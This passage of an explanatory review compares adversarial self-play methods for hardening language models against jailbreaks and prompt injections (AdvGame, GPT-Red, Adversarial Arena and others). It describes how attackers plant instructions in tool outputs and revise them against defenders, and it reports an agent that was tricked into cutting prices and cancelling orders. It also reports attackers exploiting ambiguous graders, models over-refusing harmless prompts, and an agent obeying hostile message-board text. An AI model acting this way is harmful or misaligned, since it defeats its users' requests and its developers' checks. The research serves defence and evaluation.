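Paulus and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama attacker started from a version of the model with its refusals removed. GPT-4o judged whether replies to harmful prompts caused harm. Arena-Hard measures conversational ability, and IFBench measures instruction-following.

| | Qwen: untrained / Self-RedTeam / AdvGame | Llama: untrained / Self-RedTeam / AdvGame |
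|---|---|---|
| HarmBench attacks succeeding | 31.6 / 16.8 / 4.7% | 25.0 / 14.9 / 7.4% |
| WildJailbreak attacks succeeding | 69.6 / 41.1 / 8.5% | 58.6 / 11.5 / 6.4% |
| DAN attacks succeeding | 36.3 / 36.3 / 10.3% | 49.3 / 32.3 / 42.0% |
| Disguised harmless prompts answered | 100 / 98.4 / 94.4% | 98.8 / 72.8 / 69.9% |
| XSTest harmless prompts answered | 82.4 / 82.8 / 81.2% | 84.4 / 75.6 / 88.0% |
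| Arena-Hard | 55.5 / 52.2 / 61.3 | 33.6 / 13.6 / 41.0 |
| IFBench | 29.4 / 25.9 / 30.7 | 28.2 / 22.3 / 26.4 |

Qwen became much safer and slightly more cautious, with little loss of general ability. Llama's side effects were larger. After training, it refused or failed to help with about 30% of disguised harmless prompts, up from about 1%, although it answered more of XSTest's plainer questions. Paulus and colleagues call the overall loss of compliance slight, which describes Qwen much better than Llama.

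AdvGame also defended well against attacks that adapt to the defender. PAIR's success rate against Qwen fell from 45.0% to 7.2%. The exception was GCG, which uses the model's own gradients to find attack text that is often meaningless. It succeeded 25.3% of the time against AdvGame and 23.4% against Self-RedTeam. This result is not surprising, because Paulus and colleagues limited their defence to attacks in readable language.

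The trained attacker is useful for testing other models. With ten attempts at each HarmBench goal, it succeeded on 55.6% of goals against the untrained Qwen model, more than PAIR and less than GCG.

#### Which change made the difference?

AdvGame changed several things at once, but its ablations separate some of them. All the models in this table started from Qwen2.5-7B.

| | HarmBench attacks succeeding | WildJailbreak attacks succeeding | DAN attacks succeeding | Arena-Hard |
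|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% | 52.2 |
| AdvGame with scores and GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% | 51.5 |
| AdvGame with comparisons and DPO | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 61.3 |
| The same, attacker trained only on format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% | 61.8 |
| The same, with preferences taken from scores | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% | 56.3 |
| The same, without averaged weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 60.6 |

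The version with scores and GRPO is the closest to Self-RedTeam, but it has separate weights, the new attacker reward and a different judge. It did considerably better than Self-RedTeam on WildJailbreak but only slightly better on the other two safety tests. Most of the remaining gain came with the switch to comparisons and DPO.

Without averaged weights, AdvGame did worse than Self-RedTeam on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, even though it still had two models and the new attacker reward. Separate weights and aims may help, but they were not enough here to match Self-RedTeam. The training method and the quality of the judge's decisions mattered at least as much. Training the attacker to find better jailbreaks also helped, mainly on WildJailbreak, where it halved the attack success rate.

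### Comparing the three methods

All three projects tested Qwen2.5-7B alongside its released Self-RedTeam version, but they did not score the replies in the same way. On WildJailbreak, the untrained model's attack success rate was 89.7% in the ABS evaluation and about 70% in the other two. The figures are therefore best read across each row:

| | Attacks succeeding: untrained / Self-RedTeam / new method | Disguised harmless prompts answered: untrained / Self-RedTeam / new method |
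|---|---|---|
| ABS | 89.7 / 72.6 / 75.6% | 99.2 / 99.2 / 98.8% |
| MAGIC | 70.1 / 44.2 / 19.8% | 99.2 / 98.0 / 96.8% |
| AdvGame | 69.6 / 41.1 / 8.5% | 100 / 98.4 / 94.4% |

MAGIC and AdvGame both improved greatly on Self-RedTeam, and AdvGame's larger safety gain came with somewhat more over-refusal. The PAIR attack allows another rough comparison, because its success rate against the untrained model was almost the same in both evaluations. It succeeded 25.3% of the time against MAGIC and 7.2% against AdvGame. ABS also gave the roles separate weights, but it did not improve on Self-RedTeam at this size.

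AdvGame also used far more compute. Its runs could last up to 48 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours, compared with the 8 to 16 reported for Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues compared their Qwen model with Self-RedTeam's released version, so they did not test how much of the gap a longer Self-RedTeam run would close.

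## GPT-Red: self-play red teaming at the scale of a production model

In a prompt injection, an attacker gives a language model instructions meant to make it act against the wishes of its developer or user. A direct injection comes in a chat message, while an indirect one is hidden in other material the model reads, such as an email, web page or file.

OpenAI built GPT-Red to find such attacks, as Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues describe in *GPT-Red* (2026). The attacker started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained against many defenders. Training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning of a recent production GPT-5 model. Self-RedTeam, by comparison, trained for a few hours on four GPUs.

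According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-Red finished its own training and then wrote attacks for GPT-5.6 to train on. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026, was therefore not one of those defenders. GPT-Red has its own weights, and OpenAI keeps it for internal use.

### What the attacker may do

The defenders are mostly agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. In a typical game, a user asks the agent to find a document or fix a program. GPT-Red may change one tool response (such as the text returned by a web search) or a few unimportant files. It can't change the user's instructions or how the tools work.

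GPT-Red usually receives the user's latest message and the original text that its attack will alter. It can also test draft attacks on the defender a limited number of times. After a test, it sometimes receives a record of everything the defender did, and often the probability the defender assigned to each token. It can then edit the draft and try again, or write a short program that tests many variants at once.

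An attacker with a limited number of queries does better by revising its attack after each reply than by making unconnected attempts. Wallace and colleagues compared the two approaches using an untrained attacker and the same number of attempts for each. Revising broke the defender's rules more often, and its advantage grew with the number of queries.

### The training loop

Each game has seven steps:

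1. The program draws a task, with its conversation and files, and one of the defenders.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the agent send simulated private data to an outside address.
3. The attacker writes, tests and revises drafts, then submits one final attack. The program discards the test runs.
4. The program checks that the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns zero reward.
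5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The program checks whether the attacker reached its goal and whether the defender completed the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both players.

#### Keeping the attacks valid

The fourth step prevents the attacker from winning in ways that a real criminal could not. Ordinary code does some of the checks, such as whether a changed tool response still has the right format or length, and language models do the others. For example, when GPT-Red replaces an image that the agent needs, the new image must still contain the facts required to answer the user. Otherwise the attacker could spoil the task without teaching the defender anything about malicious instructions.

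GPT-Red also trained on some jailbreaks. In those games, the program rejects prompts that already contain the harmful material and only ask for it in another form, such as a translation. It also rejects conversations that no plausible user would have.

These checks don't catch everything. In the direct injection games, a program tests whether the defender kept rules set by the developer, and some of those rules are ambiguous. One rule banned emojis, symbols and pictograms, so when the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, the checker recorded a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploited such edge cases. For later tests, OpenAI revised the grading to remove such ambiguities.

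#### Paying the defender to finish its work

In the indirect injection games, the defender has to ignore the attack and complete the user's task. Wallace and colleagues don't give the size of the rewards, but their description implies the following outcomes for a valid attack:

| What the defender does | Attacker rewarded? | Defender rewarded? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the attack and finishes the task | No | Yes |
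| Carries out the attacker's instructions | Yes | No |
| Stops work or refuses the task | No | No |

The last row means that the game isn't zero-sum. As in AdvGame, the attacker gains nothing by merely confusing the defender. The defender can't do well by refusing everything, because every game contains a legitimate user request.

A defender could still be too cautious in another way, by ignoring all instructions it finds in files. Users often want an agent to follow such instructions, for example the steps for installing a program. Training discourages this overcaution only if it includes enough tasks that require following instructions in files.

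### Frozen, single and multiple opponents

Wallace and colleagues tested the design in smaller experiments before the main run. Most of these experiments used direct injection tasks, in which the defender must follow a rule, such as never revealing a PIN, whatever the user writes. The attacker started from an internal "helpful-only" model, and the defender from a small GPT-5 model.

#### Self-play against frozen attackers

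One experiment compared defenders trained against three kinds of attacker: a frozen model with a prompt, the same kind of model that could also test its drafts, and an attacker that learned through self-play. The defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and became the most robust to attacks held out from training. The self-play attacker's success rate rose when it found a new method and fell when the defender learned to resist it. Simple commands to ignore earlier instructions appeared early in training, and more elaborate deceptions came later.

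This comparison changes two things at once, because the self-play attacker was trained and also kept adapting to the defender. The published results don't include a defender facing an attacker frozen after self-play. That case would be the closest to GPT-5.6, which learned from GPT-Red after GPT-Red's training had ended. The experiment therefore supports self-play as a way to train defenders, but doesn't show how much of the benefit remains when the attacks are used to train a new model.

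#### Training only the attacker

Wallace and colleagues also trained attackers against a defender that did not learn. These attackers did well against that defender but worse against others, and were more likely to settle on a narrow set of methods. The paper gives no data for this result, but the result is consistent with Self-RedTeam's experiment with a frozen defender.

With self-play, later versions of the attacker were better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender, old or new. This is reassuring because an attacker that adapted only to the current defender could forget how to beat previous ones.

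#### One defender or many

In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often underwent mode collapse, settling on a narrow class of attacks even though both players were learning. Adding more defenders, especially ones that resisted different kinds of attack, led the attacker to examine each one before attacking.

An invented example shows why. Suppose three methods of attack succeed at these rates against three defenders:

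| | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender 1 | 90% | 20% | 10% |
| Defender 2 | 10% | 80% | 20% |
| Defender 3 | 20% | 10% | 70% |

An attacker that faces only Defender 1 should always use method A. When all three defenders appear equally often, method A succeeds only 40% of the time, and the other methods do worse. An attacker that first tests its opponent and then picks the right method succeeds 80% of the time, so training rewards learning all three methods. This advantage disappears if one method beats every defender, so the defenders need different strengths.

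To test whether this happened, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks that had worked on each defender against the other eight. Many did not transfer, which is good evidence that the attacker tailored its attacks to its opponents. However, the paper does not compare how diverse the attacks are when the attacker trains against one defender or many, with other conditions equal. The defenders it names are also all OpenAI models, and an attacker can't learn to exploit a weakness that none of its opponents has.

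### How good an attacker GPT-Red became

The main test used scenarios from a public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Researchers from the security company Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and British and American government institutes created the contest. OpenAI built a copy of it and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in scenarios unlike those in GPT-Red's training. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of these scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants.

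Some of this lead comes from testing drafts against the defender. GPT-5.5, which was not trained as an attacker, did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could query the defender. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may discover kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

In another test, GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 each tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten unfamiliar scenarios. They made similar progress on the easier ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red continued to find attacks. These results are averages over three runs of each attacker.

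GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then posed as a trusted administrator in a message to the live agent. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order.

### GPT-5.6: learning from the weaker attacks

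OpenAI mixed GPT-Red's prompt injections into GPT-5.6's ordinary reinforcement learning. To test whether the model would generalize beyond the attacks it saw, Wallace and colleagues measured how often each attack succeeded over several trials against a defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each broad type of task, and all agentic coding tasks, in which the model edits files and runs commands.

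This is a demanding test, and it had a price, since GPT-5.6 did not train on the most effective attacks available. The main results were:

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Stronger half of the attacks, and held-out datasets and fields | Resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the contest scenarios | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Human attacks from the contest, replayed | No valid successes |
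| Direct injections by GPT-Red | 0.05% of attempts succeeded |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | Resisted 95.9% (GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2%) |

The first row is the best evidence that the training generalised, since GPT-5.6 was trained on none of these attacks, but it also contains the weakest results. A score near 50% shows that learning to resist weaker attacks gave only partial protection against stronger ones. It is not an estimate of how many prompt injections work against GPT-5.6 overall, because the test cases were chosen for their difficulty, and some errors in the labels and grading keep any model from a perfect score.

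The grader recorded one success among the replayed human attacks, but inspection showed that this was a grading mistake. The attacks were written for other models, and a replay can't adapt them to GPT-5.6. The result shows that GPT-5.6 resists a known set of attacks from 2025, but not how well it would resist new attempts by the same contestants.

#### What "below 4%" means

The 84% and 4% figures use different measures, so they can't be compared as a before and after. The 84% is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red eventually beat GPT-5.1. The 4% is a share of attempts, which OpenAI calculated by dividing the number of successful attacks by the number of times GPT-Red queried the defender (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). If GPT-Red fails 24 times in a scenario and then succeeds, the scenario counts as broken by the first measure but adds only one success in 25 attempts to the second.

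TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the exact rate as 3.77% for Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. The smaller Terra and Luna models did slightly better, at 3.32% and 2.94%. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p=0.0377$ in every scenario, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed about 44% of the time. If attacks instead always succeed in 3.77% of scenarios and never in the rest, the success rate after 15 attempts is still 3.77%. The average alone doesn't show where the true rate falls between 3.77% and 44%.

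The attacker could query GPT-5.6 many times, and OpenAI switched off the safeguards that surround the model in its products. Both conditions made GPT-5.6 look worse than it would in use. But GPT-5.6 also had the advantage of adapting last, which made it look better, because it had learned from GPT-Red's attacks while GPT-Red had never trained against it. A harder test would train GPT-Red further against GPT-5.6 and then measure again.

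#### Over-refusal and other abilities

A model can resist prompt injections by doing less. OpenAI says it checked for this with tests of general ability and over-refusal, and that "all normal capabilities remain unaffected". But neither the announcement nor the paper gives figures for the over-refusal tests, while the Self-RedTeam, MAGIC and AdvGame papers all do for theirs. OpenAI's claim may well be right, since rewarding the model for finishing the task discourages over-refusal, but outsiders can't judge the size of any increase in refusals.

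#### How much of the gain came from GPT-Red?

No published experiment compares GPT-5.6 with the same model trained without GPT-Red's attacks. Two older tests in the system card, which use fixed attacks, show that robustness was already rising. One covers connected services such as email, and the other covers web search and other tools. The scores are the share of cases in which the model resisted the attack:

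| | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected services | 64.9% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Search and other tools | 42.3% | 56.8% | 69.7% | not given | 91.0% |

Attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red contributed to this rise. They were first used in training with GPT-5.2 according to Wallace and colleagues, but with GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. If the announcement is right, the largest jump on connected services, from 64.9% to 97.1%, came before any of these attacks were used in training.

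The jailbreak results offer a rough comparison because GPT-5.6's extra training data consisted of prompt injections, and GPT-Red itself had trained less on jailbreaks. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 did. The model improved against prompt injections but not jailbreaks, which fits the view that the extra training caused the improvement. It also suggests that the improvement did not carry over much to other kinds of attack, although OpenAI calls the jailbreak results provisional.

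### Tests beyond OpenAI's own attacker

OpenAI designed GPT-Red, trained GPT-5.6 on its attacks and then ran most of the tests, often with GPT-Red again as the attacker. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that robustness "remains far from solved". The closest thing to an outside check came two months later, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported results from Gray Swan for both GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor.

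Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks from its 2026 contests, covering coding, tool use and control of a computer. It estimated a 27.0% chance that at least one of 15 attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol would succeed, averaged over the harmful actions it tested. Under the formula above, this implies an average success rate of at least 2% per attempt, which is compatible with OpenAI's 3.77%, although the attacks were different. The result is much more worrying than that of the replayed attacks from 2025, none of which succeeded.

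The Astra documents also include a test that OpenAI classes under alignment, though it closely resembles an indirect prompt injection. The agent has a browsing task but no internet connection. It can reach a simulated message board, where other messages urge it to reveal private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions in 52% of runs. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. But the result shows that a model can resist nearly all of GPT-Red's attacks and still obey hostile text in a setting its developers had not anticipated.

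#### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI says it continued to scale the GPT-Red approach with Astra. The attack success rate on the indirect injection test fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra. Astra also resisted 99.99% of direct injections, and OpenAI now regards that test as saturated, meaning it can no longer measure progress.

Gray Swan's estimate also fell, from 27.0% to 8.5%, and Astra followed none of the instructions on the message board. These results are encouraging because they don't depend on GPT-Red's attacks, but they can't isolate the effect of self-play. Astra is a more capable model with other new safety training, and OpenAI says the version Gray Swan tested had its safeguards enabled, which may account for part of the improvement.

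OpenAI also changed its fixed jailbreak tests so that half of the prompts now come from an attacker that supplied none of Astra's training data, and it reports high refusal rates for Astra. This partly answers the objection that a model trained on one attacker's work may have learned to resist only that attacker's prompts. The other models' lower scores in the same tests are less informative, because OpenAI's attackers wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models.

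### Adversarial Arena: opponents built by different teams

GPT-Red met a variety of opponents because OpenAI had many models for it to attack. Amazon got variety by having different teams of people build the players. *Adversarial Arena* (Goyal, Sahai and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition among ten university teams from the United States and Europe, in which five teams built attackers and five built defenders. The attackers tried to obtain malicious code, code with security flaws or detailed help with a cyberattack.

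The defending teams all started from the same 8-billion-parameter coding model and could retrain it or add filters and small helper models. The attacking teams could combine any open models. In each of four tournaments, every attacker held 200 conversations with every defender, each up to five exchanges long. The tournaments produced a dataset of 19,683 labelled conversations.

The teams studied the results after each tournament and rebuilt their systems for the next, so both sides adapted to each other as in self-play, but people devised the improvements. Attackers competed for rank only against other attackers, and defenders against other defenders, so a team needed methods that worked against all five opponents. The organisers could also scale a team's score by its performance on other goals, such as usefulness, to keep defenders from climbing the ranking by refusing to write code.

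#### Who decided the winner

A program first searched the defender's code for security flaws, and any flaw it found gave the attacker the win. Three people with cybersecurity experience then judged each remaining conversation, and the majority decided. Goyal and colleagues report how 3,900 of these votes came out:

| Judges who thought the attack had succeeded | Conversations |
|---|---|
| None | 2,616 |
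| One | 691 |
| Two | 369 |
| Three | 224 |

The three judges were unanimous in 73% of cases, but mostly when the attack had failed. Of the 593 conversations they marked as successful attacks, only 224 (38%) had all three votes. The automatic check can also be wrong, since such programs sometimes flag safe code, and nobody reviewed its decisions. Goyal and colleagues point out that random errors average out in the rankings but remain in the individual labels, so anyone who trains a model on the conversations will also train it on those errors.

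#### What the conversations were worth

Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B Instruct, an open model from 2023, on the dataset. They report improvements of 18.47% on a test of writing secure code and 29.42% on a test of responses to requests for help with cyberattacks. These gains show that the conversations are useful training data, but they don't by themselves show that the competition was necessary, because a similar number of security conversations from a single team might also have helped.

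The evidence for variety is more direct. Conversations from different teams differed measurably in meaning, and so did those from successive tournaments. The teams chose different models, prompts and strategies, and that range is hard to reproduce with defenders from a single company. The drawback is that the Arena adapts more slowly. Its players adapted three times, between four tournaments, and the judging drew on a pool of 30 experts, whereas GPT-Red and its opponents could adapt after every batch of games.
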